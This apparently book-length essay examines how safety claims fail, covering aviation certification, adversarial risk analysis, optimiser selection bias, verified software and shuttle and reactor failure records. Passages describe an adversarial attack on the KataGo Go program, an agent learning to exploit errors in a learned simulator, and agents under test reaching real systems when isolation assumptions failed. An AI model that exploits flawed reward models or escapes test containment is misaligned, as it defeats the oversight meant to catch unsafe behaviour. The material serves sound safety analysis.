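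More time would not necessarily have prevented the other accidents. Airlines had more than five years of probe incidents to learn from, but they treated each safe landing as a sign that the risk was tolerable. The crew that flew the 737 MAX on October 28 reported the disagreeing instruments, but not that the control column had shaken or that they had switched off the stabiliser motor. The mechanics therefore treated the fault as an instrument problem, and the aircraft took off the next morning with the same faulty sensor.

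After the Lion Air crash, the FAA reminded pilots of the procedure for stopping the stabiliser while Boeing worked on new software. An internal FAA analysis in December 2018 estimated that, without a correction, the MAX fleet could have about 15 more fatal accidents over its lifetime. The agency let the aircraft keep flying because it expected the reminder to control the risk until the software was ready, even though this still relied on pilots responding in a way that the Lion Air crew had not.

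### Why the assurance needs reports from service

Flight tests cannot show that a dangerous failure is as rare as the rules require. If a failure does not occur in 3,000 hours of testing, engineers can conclude with 95% confidence only that it happens less than about once in 1,000 hours. The rest of the argument relies on calculations whose assumptions can be badly wrong, as they were for the Boeing 787's battery.

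Airlines collect experience much faster. A fleet of 6,000 aircraft flying eight hours a day accumulates about 17.5 million hours a year, so a failure that happens once in 10 million hours should appear once or twice a year. Even this fleet would need about 170 years without a failure to support a claim of one failure in a billion hours. But its flights can reveal within months that an assumption about ice or pilots is wrong, if crews report what happened. Authorities can then order changes through airworthiness directives, which are legally binding. Without these reports and directives, a certificate would rest almost entirely on what the manufacturer had anticipated.

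Incident reports are most useful when they include the operating conditions and the crew's actions, because a reviewer can then check whether the aircraft was inside its certification envelope and whether the pilots did what the safety analysis assumed. If the aircraft was outside the envelope or the pilots acted differently, the incident is evidence against the certificate even if no one was hurt.

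Aviation has become very safe under this combination of rules and corrections. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra calculated in 2024 that a passenger's risk of dying in an accident or attack was about 1 in 13.7 million per boarding between 2018 and 2022, a period that includes both MAX crashes. Between 1968 and 1977, the risk was about 1 in 350,000. Better engines, navigation and training also contributed, so the comparison does not measure the effect of certification alone.

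An industry's average accident rate is also weak evidence about a new feature. In 2018, roughly one airline flight in four million worldwide ended in a fatal accident. The MAX had two fatal crashes in well under a million flights, although most of its design had changed little from earlier 737s with excellent records. A reviewer would have learned more by asking what was new about the MAX, how many hours each new part had flown, and who had watched ordinary pilots deal with that part's failure.

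## Is something searching for the gap? Nature, adversaries and optimisers

The icing tests had left out the ice crystals that blocked Air France 447's probes, but this omission did not cause the crystals to form. A burglar or a hacker, however, looks for what the tests left out. The same error in a model can therefore be almost harmless in one setting and disastrous in another.

Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, drew this distinction in the 1950s. In *Progress and Entropy*, he pictured the disorder that scientists struggle against as one of two devils. The Augustinian devil is only our own ignorance. It may be very hard to understand, but once we understand it, it doesn't change its behaviour to confuse us again. The Manichaean devil wants to win, so it bluffs, keeps its methods secret and changes them when we begin to understand them.

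Wiener thought that nature was the first kind. A physicist can make many mistakes over years of work on an experiment and still succeed through one good idea, whereas a chess player can lose a game through one mistake because the opponent is watching for it. He added that scientists' habit of expecting an honest enemy made them easy to fool in war and politics. That habit is usually safe for engineers who work against wind and water. Once they understood flutter, the wind did not adapt to bring bridges down in another way.

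### Meeting a gap and looking for it

Suppose a model is wrong in one condition out of a million. A system that meets 1,000 random conditions has a 0.1% chance of meeting the bad one. After a million, the chance is about 63% (1 − 0.999999^1,000,000), but the system still fails only about once in a million uses.

Someone who deliberately runs the million trials has the same 63% chance of finding the gap, and can then return to it whenever they like. If they practise on a copy of the system, the owner's records will show no failures before the first real attack.

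Hints make the search much faster. A six-digit combination lock has a million settings, so a thief who works through them in random order needs about 500,000 tries on average. If the lock clicks whenever a digit is right, the thief needs at most ten tries per digit, or 60 in all.

### Why past attacks are a poor guide

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the new US Department of Homeland Security turned to probabilistic risk assessment, which analysts had developed for reactor accidents. The formula was

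Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence

where threat is the probability of an attack, vulnerability is the probability that it succeeds if it happens, and consequence is the resulting loss. Cox (2008), in *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”*, objected that directly estimating what an intelligent opponent will do can produce ambiguous or mistaken figures.

Ezell, Bennett and colleagues defended the approach in *Probabilistic risk analysis and terrorism risk* (2010). They accepted that terrorists may adapt to defences, but argued that every probability depends on what the analyst knows, whether it concerns a terrorist or a machine.

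Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, replied that an attack also depends on what the attacker knows, which may include the analysis itself. Suppose experts rank five possible attacks from most to least likely. An attacker who has seen the ranking might avoid the top two because they are probably well defended and the bottom two because they are probably too difficult, and so choose the third. A different attacker might trust the experts and try whichever attack they think is most likely to succeed, in which case a random ranking would predict the attack just as well.

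Past success rates can mislead even if the attacker never sees them. Brown and Cox illustrate this with invented figures for two types of attack:

| Attackers | Attack A succeeded | Attack B succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| All | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |
| Elite | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |

B is easier than A for both groups, but looks harder in the first row only because ordinary attackers made nearly all the attempts on it. A defender who has only that row would strengthen the defences against A. If the new defences push the 1,100 attackers from A to B, and each group's success rate at B stays the same, successes rise from 505 to about 919.

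An adversary can also choose when to act. Suppose the chance of a successful break-in varies evenly between 0% and 100% from day to day, as guards change shifts and equipment breaks down. A break-in on a random day succeeds half the time, but a burglar who waits for a day when the chance is at least 90% succeeds 95% of the time, and waits ten days on average.

What the attacker can find out in advance may even change which defence is best. In another of Brown and Cox's examples, plan A has a 30% chance of success and plan B has 60%. A successful attack on an unprotected target kills a million people. The defender can reduce this to 100,000 at one target or to 200,000 at both. The attacker seems certain to choose B, so protecting B looks best. But an attacker who can test B first will switch to A whenever the test shows that B would fail. The expected deaths are then:

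| What the attacker can test | Protect B only | Protect both partly |
|---|---|---|
| Neither plan | 60,000 | 120,000 |
| B only | 180,000 | 144,000 |
| Both plans (choosing A if both would work) | 342,000 | 144,000 |

A defender who doesn't know which row applies can choose the defence with the least bad worst case, as Brown and Cox recommend, which here means protecting both. This adds 60,000 expected deaths if the attacker can't test anything.

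They also claim that the risk in this example is lowest when the attacker can research both plans, because an attacker who learns that both would fail doesn't attack. Their own figures contradict this. Compared with no research, researching both plans lowers the chance of an attack from 100% to 72% but raises an attack's chance of success from 60% to 100%, so the overall chance of a successful attack rises from 60% to 72%.

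Ezell replied in a letter that intelligence analysts already consider what terrorists know, and that toy examples don't prove that other methods would work on real problems. Brown and Cox (2011), in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful*, answered that analysts can't consider knowledge they don't have, and that one counterexample is enough to disprove a general claim. Ezell had also mentioned a military system for forecasting crises, with a target of 80% accuracy. Brown and Cox quote an evaluation that found a simple model could come close to that target mostly by predicting more of whatever had just happened. Such a model misses the start and end of every conflict.

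Brown and Cox have the better argument about the formula, although their invented examples cannot show how often it misleads in practice. Ezell's point about scale still matters, because a government with thousands of possible targets has to set priorities somehow. Cox suggests choosing a defence by predicting the attacker's best response to each option, but that requires knowing what the attacker wants and can do. The National Academies' *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) took a middle position. It called risk as "a function of" threat, vulnerability and consequence a suitable framework, but warned that pitfalls in risk analysis tools can sometimes invalidate the results. A function can allow the three quantities to affect one another, but analysts lose those interactions when they multiply three separate estimates.

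### The lowest of 100 estimates

A search can find a model's errors without anyone being hostile. Suppose an engineer compares 100 designs that all have a true risk of 1.0. The estimates are right on average, but they contain independent random errors that follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.2. The engineer picks the design with the lowest estimate:

| Designs compared | Average of the lowest estimate | True risk of the chosen design |
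|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 0.69 | 1.0 |
| 100 | 0.50 | 1.0 |
| 1,000 | 0.35 | 1.0 |

This is selection bias, and it grows as the search becomes more thorough. MacRae and Watkins, in *A Disaster Waiting to Happen*, compare it to a golf tournament with 100 players. The winner is probably good but was probably also lucky that day, so the winning score is a poor forecast of their next round. On average, luck contributes more to the win when there are more players and less when they play more rounds. Staff at Hamaoka deliberately selected favourable earthquake simulations, but an engineer who honestly looks for the safest design makes a similar error.

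MacRae and Watkins also calculated the least risky mix of 50 currencies from five years of monthly returns. It combined large holdings of French francs and Norwegian kroner with bets against several other European currencies. Its estimated volatility was 0.26%, but in later data it was 7.43%, about 29 times as high, so the estimate was useless for the portfolio a cautious investor would buy. The same data gave a good estimate for the riskiest mix, which such an investor would avoid. Its estimated volatility was 51%, and in later data it was 52%.

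The size of the error depends on how much data there is for each asset. Suppose returns are independent and follow a bell curve, and an investor uses T past returns to find the least risky mix of N assets. The formulas in Basak, Jagannathan and Ma (2004), in *A Jackknife Estimator for Tracking Error Variance of Optimal Portfolios*, then imply that

actual volatility / estimated volatility ≈ T / (T − N)

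With 750 daily returns and 200 shares, volatility after the mix is chosen should in theory be about 1.36 times the volatility in the data used to choose it. With 700 shares, the ratio would be 15. Basak and colleagues tested the 200 largest American shares, choosing the mix that should stay closest to the S&P 500 index. The volatility of the difference between the mix and the index was 0.94% in the data used to choose the mix and 1.46% afterwards. That ratio of 1.55 is somewhat worse than in theory. The standard statistical correction removes only about half of the bias, even in theory.

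The most direct check is to re-estimate the chosen option's risk from data that were not used to choose it. If there are no new data, MacRae and Watkins suggest finding the safest portfolio the model allows and checking whether its risk figure is believable. If it isn't, the analyst raises the figure to a believable minimum. A minimum of 5% would have reduced the currency error from a factor of 29 to about 1.5.

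### When the risk model also chooses the trades

A similar error arose at LTCM because it used the same covariance matrix, a table of volatilities and correlations, both to choose positions and to measure risk. Jorion concludes that this practice inevitably biases the risk measurement.

For example, suppose two unrelated trades both have a true volatility of 10%, but by chance their volatilities in the data are 5% and 15%.

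| Portfolio | Estimated volatility | True volatility |
|---|---|---|
| Half in each trade | 7.9% | 7.1% |
| Mix with the lowest estimated volatility (90% and 10%) | 4.7% | 9.1% |

If the fund splits its money equally, the two errors roughly cancel. If it minimises the estimated risk, it puts 90% of its money into the trade that looks safer in the data than it is. The portfolio becomes riskier while its estimated risk falls. Adding a 25% safety margin to both volatilities would not change the split, and would raise the estimate only to 5.9%.

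Random errors of this kind were probably not LTCM's main problem. They would have shown up early, but the fund's actual volatility before the crisis was lower than its model's estimate. Jorion's other explanation fits better, that the fund's method led it to positions that seemed from recent history to offer arbitrage profits but were also bets on extreme events, like selling options. Anyone who searches data from calm years for high profits at low risk will tend to choose such trades.

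A bank can have this problem even if it never runs an optimiser. MacRae and Watkins point out that traders with a VaR limit and a bonus based on profits will look for trades with high expected returns and low VaR, including trades whose risk the model underestimates. Since all the bank's traders have the same incentive, the same hidden risk can end up in many separate portfolios. MacRae and Watkins therefore advise banks never to limit traders' positions by historical VaR alone.

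### Loan pools built to pass

Arrangers of mortgage CDOs had the rating agencies' software, so they could change the loans in a pool and immediately see how the rating changed.

Suppose the software uses only the average credit score in a pool. Borrowers who score 700 default 4% of the time, those who score 620 default 10% of the time, and those who score 540 default 30% of the time. A pool of borrowers who all score 620 has a default rate of 10%, while a pool split evenly between 700s and 540s has the same average score but a default rate of 17%. If the second pool is cheaper to buy, the arranger has a reason to choose it.

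An arranger can end up exploiting the model's errors just by comparing prices and ratings, without wanting investors to lose money or even knowing that the model is wrong. The agency's record with older pools is also weaker evidence about new ones, because nobody built the older pools to suit the software. Arrangers with access to the software could build pools this way, but their access doesn't show how much of the later losses the practice caused.

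### Bacteria adapt without a plan

Wiener's two devils are hard to apply to bacteria, which don't intend to defeat a drug but still change in response to it. Suppose an infection contains a billion bacteria, and one in 100 million happens to carry a mutation that protects it against an antibiotic. The drug kills all but about ten. If the survivors divide every half hour and nothing else kills them, there are a billion again after about 13 hours, and the drug no longer works.

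In the same chapter, Wiener explains how this can happen without a purpose. Following Darwin, he says that living things vary, pass on their characteristics and die out if they fit their surroundings badly, which leaves forms of life that seem purposeful. So it is more useful for an engineer to ask how many variations something tries, and whether the successful ones multiply, before asking about intent.

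Adding a second drug helps a great deal if resistance to it needs a separate, equally rare mutation. Only one bacterium in 10¹⁶ would then have both mutations, so the chance that a population of a billion contains one would be about one in ten million. But if a single mutation protects against both drugs, the second drug adds nothing, which is another example of common-cause failure.

Intent still matters for testing. A doctor can grow a sample of bacteria in a laboratory and see which drugs kill it, because bacteria don't deliberately hide what they can survive. But a human attacker may behave well during a test, or keep a method secret until it is most useful.

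### Go programs and learned simulators

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) shows how a search can defeat a very strong AI system. Researchers trained an attacking program against KataGo, which plays the board game Go far better than any human. Players capture stones by completely surrounding them. The attacker got KataGo to build a ring-shaped group and then surrounded it, and KataGo did not respond in time. Ordinary games had given little sign of this weakness.

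The attack could beat KataGo even when the program used up to 10 million steps of search per move. One of the researchers, an expert Go player, learned the method and beat a range of superhuman programs without a computer's help, so a second Go program would have given little protection as a backup.

KataGo's developer then added positions from the attacks to its training. According to *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024), researchers trained a new ring attack that won 65% of its games against a version from December 2023. The developer added positions from that attack too, but another version of the attack won 56% of its games against KataGo as of May 2024. These win rates were lower than those against the original program, so the training had probably made attacks harder to find. But each defence covered the attacks already known, and the researchers could search for new ones.

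An AI system can also find errors in a model during its own training. Developers sometimes train an agent in a learned simulator, a program trained on recorded data to predict what each action will do. The agent tries many actions and repeats the ones that score well. For example, a warehouse simulator might be trained on records in which no robot ever took a corner at full speed. If the simulator wrongly predicts that the load will stay on at that speed, a robot rewarded for fast deliveries will learn to take corners at full speed. Because this scores well, further training in the same simulator will reinforce the mistake. The developers need to test the behaviour with a real robot, then add the results to the simulator's data.

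The barriers around a test also depend on assumptions. In 2026, AI laboratories reported that agents under test had reached real systems because assumptions about isolation were wrong.

A reviewer can ask who has tried to break a system, for how long and with what access. If a million random trials find nothing, any gap is probably rare, but one may still exist. A gap that affects one condition in 100 million has a 99% chance of escaping a million trials, and an opponent who can run 100 million has a 63% chance of finding it. A mathematical proof can rule out every attack within a model, which no number of trials can do. But attackers have broken security protocols that had valid proofs by doing things the proofs left out.

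## Does the proof cover the system as it runs? Verified software

One of those protocols was WPA2, which protected nearly all modern Wi-Fi networks. Researchers proved in 2005 that its opening exchange of messages was secure, and nobody found a weakness in the design for more than a decade. In 2017 the security researcher Mathy Vanhoef broke it with an attack that did not contradict the proof.

Programmers can also prove theorems about the code itself, and companies now use verified code in web browsers and messaging apps. These proofs are usually right, but they cover only part of the computer a user depends on.

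### What a machine-checked proof establishes

The programmer writes a specification, a mathematical statement of what the program must do, and a proof that the program does it for every possible input. A proof checker, itself a program, then verifies every step. It doesn't matter who wrote the proof or how confusing it is, as long as the checker works.

The proof takes several other things as given:

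- The specification describes what people want.
- The compiler, which turns the programmer's code into instructions for the processor, keeps its meaning.
- The hardware does what its manual describes.
- Unverified code around the proved part behaves as the proof assumes.
- The checker accepts only valid proofs.

Specifications are easy to get wrong. If the specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in ascending order, a program that always returns an empty list meets it. The specification also has to require that the output contain the same items as the input.

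### What seL4's proofs leave out

seL4 is an operating-system kernel, the part of an operating system that controls which program may use which memory. Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2009) proved that its C code always follows its specification, assuming that the compiler, the hardware and some code in assembly language (written almost directly as processor instructions) were correct. The project has since removed the compiler from that list on some types of processor, by proving that the compiled program matches the C code.

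seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists the remaining assumptions. About 340 lines of assembly code must be correct on ARM processors, and the proof starts only after about 1,200 lines of boot code have loaded the kernel properly. The hardware must match the formal model and run within its operating conditions. Devices that write directly to memory must not overwrite the kernel. In one area, the kernel's own use of memory, the checker can't confirm that the team has listed every necessary condition, so users have to trust that it did.

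A separate proof covers confidentiality: secrets don't leak from one program to another. It assumes that the hardware model includes every route by which information could escape, which the project acknowledges is false. The proof covers information stored in the kernel but not timing, so a program could still guess a secret from how long an operation takes.

This document is unusually useful to a reviewer because it sets out what to inspect in one page. It also advises anyone worried about the proof to question these assumptions first.

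### Sixteen bugs in three verified systems

*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) looked for faults in three research systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. A distributed system keeps copies of the same data on several computers, so the service survives if one fails. The computers follow a protocol to keep the copies consistent, and these protocols are notoriously hard to program correctly.

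The researchers read the code and specifications and tested the systems while duplicating network messages, interrupting disk writes and causing other errors. When they found a bug in one system, they looked for it in the other two. They also checked for bugs known from unverified systems.

| Where the fault lay | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unverified code connecting the proved part to the network and disk | 11 | A Verdi server assumed that each network read would deliver a whole request, and crashed when it got part of one |
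| Verification tools | 3 | IronFleet's tools could report that an incorrect program had passed |
| Specification | 2 | IronFleet's specification did not require the server to ignore duplicate requests |
| Proved protocols | 0 | |

Nine of the 11 bugs in the connecting code could make a server crash or hang, which is serious in systems built to survive crashes. One crash happened inside code generated from a proved function. When a computer had fallen more than 500,000 requests behind, the function ran out of memory while listing the missing entries. Its answer would have been correct, but the proof did not cover its memory use.

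Because the specification had no rule about duplicates, a verified server could charge a customer twice if a payment request arrived twice. IronFleet did discard duplicates, but the researchers changed seven lines of code to disable that check and the program still passed verification. Its developers replied that they already knew the specification omitted this rule, and that their definition of correctness did not include it.

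Three prototypes and 16 bugs are a small sample, and the researchers may have missed some bugs. But they spent more than eight months looking specifically for protocol errors and found none in the prototypes, though they found many in the bug reports of mature systems without proofs.

### A handshake proved secure and then broken

When a phone joins a Wi-Fi network, it exchanges four messages with the router to agree on a fresh encryption key. The phone installs the key after the third message. It then numbers each packet it sends and encrypts the packet using the key and the number. This is safe only if the phone never uses the same number twice with the same key.

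Messages sometimes get lost, so the router resends the third message if it receives no reply. Vanhoef's *Key Reinstallation Attacks* showed that the phone would then reinstall the same key and restart its numbering. An attacker could cause this by blocking the reply.

To see why the repeated numbers matter, suppose a cipher adds a secret digit to each digit of a message and drops any tens. If the secret digit is 9, a 4 in one message becomes a 3, and a 6 in another becomes a 5. The scrambled digits differ by 2, just as the originals do, so an eavesdropper who knows one message can work out the other.

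The 2005 proof established that the key stays secret and that both sides are who they claim to be. Both remained true during the attack, but the proof did not model when a device installs the key. Researchers had also proved the encryption method secure, as long as the numbers it uses never repeat. Vanhoef (2017) points out in *Key Reinstallation Attacks*, the slides for a conference talk, that nobody had proved the two secure together.

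Even a careful programmer who followed the standard would have had this problem. In Vanhoef's tests, Windows and iOS resisted the main attack because they violated the standard by ignoring the repeated message, though a variant still worked against them. Researchers later built a formal model that included repeated numbers. It reproduced the attack, and they used it to prove that some of the proposed repairs were sufficient. The fault therefore lay in what the first model left out, which a larger model could include.

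### Processors that work ahead

The Spectre flaws broke an assumption about hardware. Suppose a program holds a list of 16 items and someone requests item 1,000. The program checks the list's length and rejects the request. But the processor may have to wait for the length to arrive from memory, so to save time it guesses that the check will succeed and starts fetching the item. When the guess proves wrong, it discards the result.

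*Spectre Attacks* (Kocher, Genkin and colleagues, 2018) showed that these discarded steps leave traces in the cache, a small, fast memory that holds recently used data. Designers had assumed the steps were harmless to security, but an attacker can infer the secret by timing later reads to see what is in the cache. The researchers read another program's memory this way, and wrote code for a web page that could read data from the browser running it. The flaw affected processors from Intel, AMD and ARM, used in billions of devices.

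A proof that the program never returns item 1,000 is still correct, but the belief that a program can reveal only what it returns was wrong. seL4's listed assumptions exclude timing, and therefore this kind of attack, from its confidentiality proof. Users who need protection against such attacks have to get it elsewhere.

### Disputed bugs in verified cryptography

Cryptographic code is well suited to proof because the algorithms are short and mistakes can do serious harm. In *The strengths and limits of formal verification*, Bhargavan (2026) reviews nine years of HACL\*, a library used in Firefox and Linux. Its developers wrote 245,000 lines of verified code, from which they generated 135,000 lines of C and assembly. Twice they found a mistake in a specification and had to change the code and proofs. More often, users found bugs in 1,800 lines of unverified C that adapt the library to different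 machines.

Bhargavan also works on a newer library, libcrux, at the company Cryspen. He wrote in February 2026 that people had found several bugs in it, but none in the verified code.

Kobeissi disagrees in *Verification Theatre* (2026). He describes 13 vulnerabilities in libcrux and a related library, and places nine in unverified code. One of these nine caused decryption failures in the messaging app Signal. He argues that the other four are errors in the verified specifications and proofs, including a wrong constant, a missing mathematical step and a false proof about converting data to bytes. In another case, the developers had told the checker to accept some statements without proof, and a wrong specification of multiplication made the results unsound.

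The preprint has one author, who is in a public dispute with the company. Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code* (2026), from Kobeissi's firm, complains that the company blocked the firm's account and closed its proposed fixes. Part of the disagreement may be over what counts as a bug, since a mistake in a specification isn't necessarily a bug in the code that runs. But such a mistake does mean that the proof establishes less than users think. Since the code is public, other experts can check the four claims.

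Kobeissi (2026), in *Verification Facade*, raises a more general problem with the tool used on libcrux. The tool translates the library's Rust code into another language for the proof, and he reports several kinds of difference between the two versions. If he is right, a proof can be valid for the translation while the program people run still has a security problem.

### Programs and proofs written by AI

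AI systems have made proofs much easier to write. Ten AI agents wrote lean-zip, a file compression program, in Lean, a programming language and proof checker, and proved theorems about it. The main theorem is that compressing any data smaller than a gigabyte and then decompressing it returns the original. That theorem alone would also hold for a program that left its input unchanged, and it doesn't cover compressed files crafted by an attacker.

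kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes what happened when another AI agent attacked it with more than 105 million automatically generated tests. The agent found no memory errors in the verified code, but did find two bugs outside it. The part that reads archive files, which nobody had verified, crashed on a 156-byte file that claimed to contain several exabytes of data.

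The second bug was in the software that every Lean program needs to run. To store n bytes, it sets aside n + 24 bytes of memory. If n is 2⁶⁴ − 1, the largest number that fits in 64 bits, the sum is too large to fit and wraps round to 23. The program then tries to put a vast amount of data into 23 bytes.

Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) presents a nonsensical proof that Lean marked as correct because of a similar mismatch. Lean can let a proof rely on the result of running compiled code. For one text function, the compiled code returned a whole piece of text, but the result was empty under Lean's logic. Anything can be proved from such a contradiction. The fault lay outside the proof checker, and a reader could have noticed it because Lean lists the extra axiom the proof depends on.

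Two bugs in July 2026 were in the checker itself, and either could make it accept any theorem, even a false one. Lean (2026) credits the discovery of the first to a researcher working with an AI model. An AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an unsolved problem about whole numbers, exposed the second. A separate checker did not have the second bug, but Lean (2026) warns that one proof could exploit that bug together with a different one in the separate checker. Using two checkers therefore protects less against someone deliberately looking for bugs than against accidental errors.

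Mistakes in specifications are more ordinary and probably more common. *Certified Program Synthesis with a Multi-Modal Verifier* (2026) reports 16 faults among 189 specifications in one benchmark that tests whether AI can write verified programs, and 18 among 161 in another. *Small Harnesses, Default Checks, Limited Coverage* (2026) also found specification errors in ten of 24 open-source projects.

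In *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026), AI agents built two checkers for each type of proof file, so that a mistake in one would make the two disagree. Reviewers found defects in the specifications and trusted code that the agents' own tests had missed. The paper acknowledges that the two checkers can still share a mistake in the specification. No human had read the trusted code that reads the files.

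### What proof has prevented

The strongest evidence for verification comes from compilers. Researchers have tested them by generating random C programs and checking whether the compiled versions gave the right answers. Such studies have found thousands of bugs in conventional compilers. In CompCert, a C compiler with a proved core, a 2011 study found bugs in the unverified front end, which reads the programmer's code, but none in the verified parts that optimise it, according to kirancodes.me.

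The American defence research agency DARPA tried verification on aircraft in a programme called HACMS. Engineers rebuilt the software of a small drone and of a helicopter that can fly without a pilot, and used seL4 on the helicopter. Professional attackers, who started with control of one part of the helicopter's computer, could not break out of it to interfere with the flight. The result is impressive given their access, but the engineers had also redesigned much of the software, so the proofs were not the only reason the attackers failed.

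This record supports the claim that proof removes errors within its scope and that the remaining errors are mostly at the boundary of that scope. It is unlikely that people failed to look for errors inside it, since the compiler tests, the attack on lean-zip and the eight-month search for protocol errors all targeted verified code. Kobeissi's four cases are the main challenge to this claim, but even those concern specifications and proofs that established less than they seemed to.

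The boundary is also small enough to inspect. In the study by Fonseca and colleagues, the faulty parts were usually only a few hundred lines long, a tiny fraction of everything the proofs relied on. The researchers' tests for those parts could detect 13 of the 16 bugs.

A reviewer can test a specification by deliberately breaking the program. In the sorting example, the reviewer deletes the code that copies the items into the output and runs the checker again. If the program still passes, the specification never required the items to be there. Fonseca and colleagues automated this by disabling one piece of code at a time. A reviewer can also quickly test a specification by running it on sample inputs. In one of the two problem sets for AI, this exposed 13 faulty specifications in nine minutes.

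## Have stated probabilities matched the record?

A system said to fail once in 100,000 uses may fail tomorrow even if the claim is correct. To test the claim, a reviewer needs the stated probability, the number of trials and the number of failures. The reviewer can then calculate how likely at least that many failures would be if the claim were correct.

### The odds of losing a shuttle

After the Challenger accident, the physicist Richard Feynman reported in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* that engineers put the risk of losing a shuttle at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. If the managers were right, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

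The shuttle flew 135 times, and NASA lost two. If each flight has the same independent probability p of ending in a loss, the chance of two or more losses is

1 − (1 − p)¹³⁵ − 135 × p × (1 − p)¹³⁴

The table applies this to five estimates. The second is NASA's estimate before Challenger, according to its director of shuttle operations, quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Although Safer, Space Shuttle Is Still a Risky Ride*. The third and fifth come from early studies that *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* (Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, 2014) compares with the later record.

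| Stated risk per flight | Expected losses in 135 flights | Chance of two or more |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 (managers) | 0.001 | 1 in 1.1 million |
| 1 in 10,000 (NASA before Challenger) | 0.01 | 1 in 11,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 (highest risk in the Wiggins study's range) | 0.1 | 0.8% |
| 1 in 100 (engineers) | 1.4 | 39% |
| 1 in 35 (Weatherwax study) | 3.9 | 90% |

The record is overwhelming evidence against the managers' figure, but it isn't enough to show which of the last two estimates is better. If the risk were 1 in 35 per flight, the chance of two or fewer losses in 135 flights would still be 26%. Two losses in that many flights are compatible with any risk from about 1 in 550 to 1 in 19.

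Before the first shuttle launch, NASA had better evidence of the risk in the record of earlier solid-fuel rockets. A safety officer told Feynman that 121 of nearly 2,900 had failed, and Feynman thought a failure rate of 1 in 50 was reasonable for a mature design. NASA officials answered that those rockets had carried no crew, and that on a crewed vehicle the probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0." Feynman asked whether they meant it was close to 1 or ought to be. Jones reports in *The Challenger tragedy was caused by an Apollo mistake, terminating risk analysis* that one study found a historical failure rate of about 1 in 40 for the boosters, but NASA chose to assume 1 in 1,000 or even 1 in 10,000.

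Feynman also treated near failures as evidence. He argued that if the risk had really been 1 in 100,000, NASA should have seen an almost unbroken run of uneventful flights, not repeated O-ring damage. He applied the same reasoning to the main engines, which had failed seriously about 16 times in 250,000 seconds of running, 13 of them in the first half. He guessed that the next 250,000 seconds would bring at least one new surprise. Since an engine runs for about 500 seconds per flight, his guess implied a risk of 1 in 500 per engine per flight, whereas NASA's managers claimed 1 in 100,000.

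### NASA's later estimate for the first flights

Hamlin (2011), in *Shuttle Risk Progression*, used NASA's latest risk model and 30 years of flights to calculate the risk at earlier stages of the programme. Benjamin and colleagues give the result for the first flight as 1 in 12. A news report on collectSPACE, a space-history site, gives slightly higher risks from a NASA study, 1 in 9 for each of the first nine flights and 1 in 10 for each of the next 16. At those odds, the expected number of losses in the first 25 flights was 2.6. NASA lost one shuttle in those flights, and the chance of losing no more than one was about 25%, so the estimate is plausible but may be somewhat high.

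It also relies on what NASA learned from the two accidents. When Benjamin and colleagues removed that knowledge, they found that a detailed assessment just before Challenger's last flight would have put the risk at roughly 1 in 50, about a fifth of its true value. That is still 2,000 times the managers' figure, so most of the managers' error came from ignoring evidence they already had.

### The Boeing 787 battery

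On January 7, 2013, a lithium-ion battery caught fire in a Boeing 787 parked in Boston. Nine days later, a battery of the same model failed on a flight in Japan, and the crew made an emergency landing. According to NTSB's *Auxiliary Power Unit Battery Fire, Japan Airlines Boeing 787-8* (2014), Boeing's safety assessment had estimated that a battery cell would vent, releasing gas or smoke, about once in 10 million flight hours. The whole fleet had flown less than 52,000 hours when the two batteries failed.

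At Boeing's estimated rate, 0.0052 events would be expected in that time, and the chance of two or more would be about 1 in 74,000. Each aircraft carried two of these batteries, so if the estimate applied to a single battery, the chance rises to about 1 in 19,000. Either way, the estimate was almost certainly much too low.

Boeing based its figure on about 14,000 industrial cells from the 787 battery's manufacturer, GS Yuasa, none of which had failed. As with flight tests, 95% confidence requires about three times the claimed interval without a failure. For one eight-cell 787 battery, that is 240 million cell-hours, or about two years of continuous use for each industrial cell. The industrial cells may well have run that long. The weak step was assuming that cells in aircraft would fail as rarely as cells in industry, since GS Yuasa's analysis did not compare how the two were used or their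 operating conditions.

### How many reactor meltdowns?

The Reactor Safety Study, an American assessment from the 1970s, estimated a 1 in 20,000 chance of a core melt per reactor-year (one reactor operating for one year). Benjamin and colleagues count three accidents worldwide that seriously damaged the fuel, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, in about 15,000 reactor-years. That is a core-damage frequency of one per 5,000 reactor-years.

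The study's figure implies 0.75 accidents in that time and a 4% chance of three or more. A more cautious calculated figure of 1 in 10,000 raises that chance to 19%. The record therefore suggests the study was too optimistic, but this evidence is far weaker than the evidence against NASA's managers.

Researchers disagree about what to count. *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (2012) gives three to five core-damage events in 10,000 to 15,000 reactor-years. The count is five if each of the three reactors that melted at Fukushima counts separately. These figures imply a rate between one per 5,000 and one per 2,000 reactor-years. Counting the reactors separately makes sense for measuring how many were damaged, but a formula that assumes independent accidents then exaggerates the evidence, because one tsunami caused all three meltdowns.

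A study summarised in *Nuclear security* (2016) gives an estimate between the two, at 1 in 3,704. Its researchers used lists from the Guardian newspaper and the energy researcher Benjamin Sovacool because the International Atomic Energy Agency publishes no list of accidents. *Reassessing the safety of nuclear power* instead measures accidents by their cost, and includes more than three times as many accidents as studies that use only the official severity scale. The larger sample is better for finding trends, but it isn't directly comparable with a core-damage frequency because it includes accidents elsewhere in the nuclear fuel cycle.

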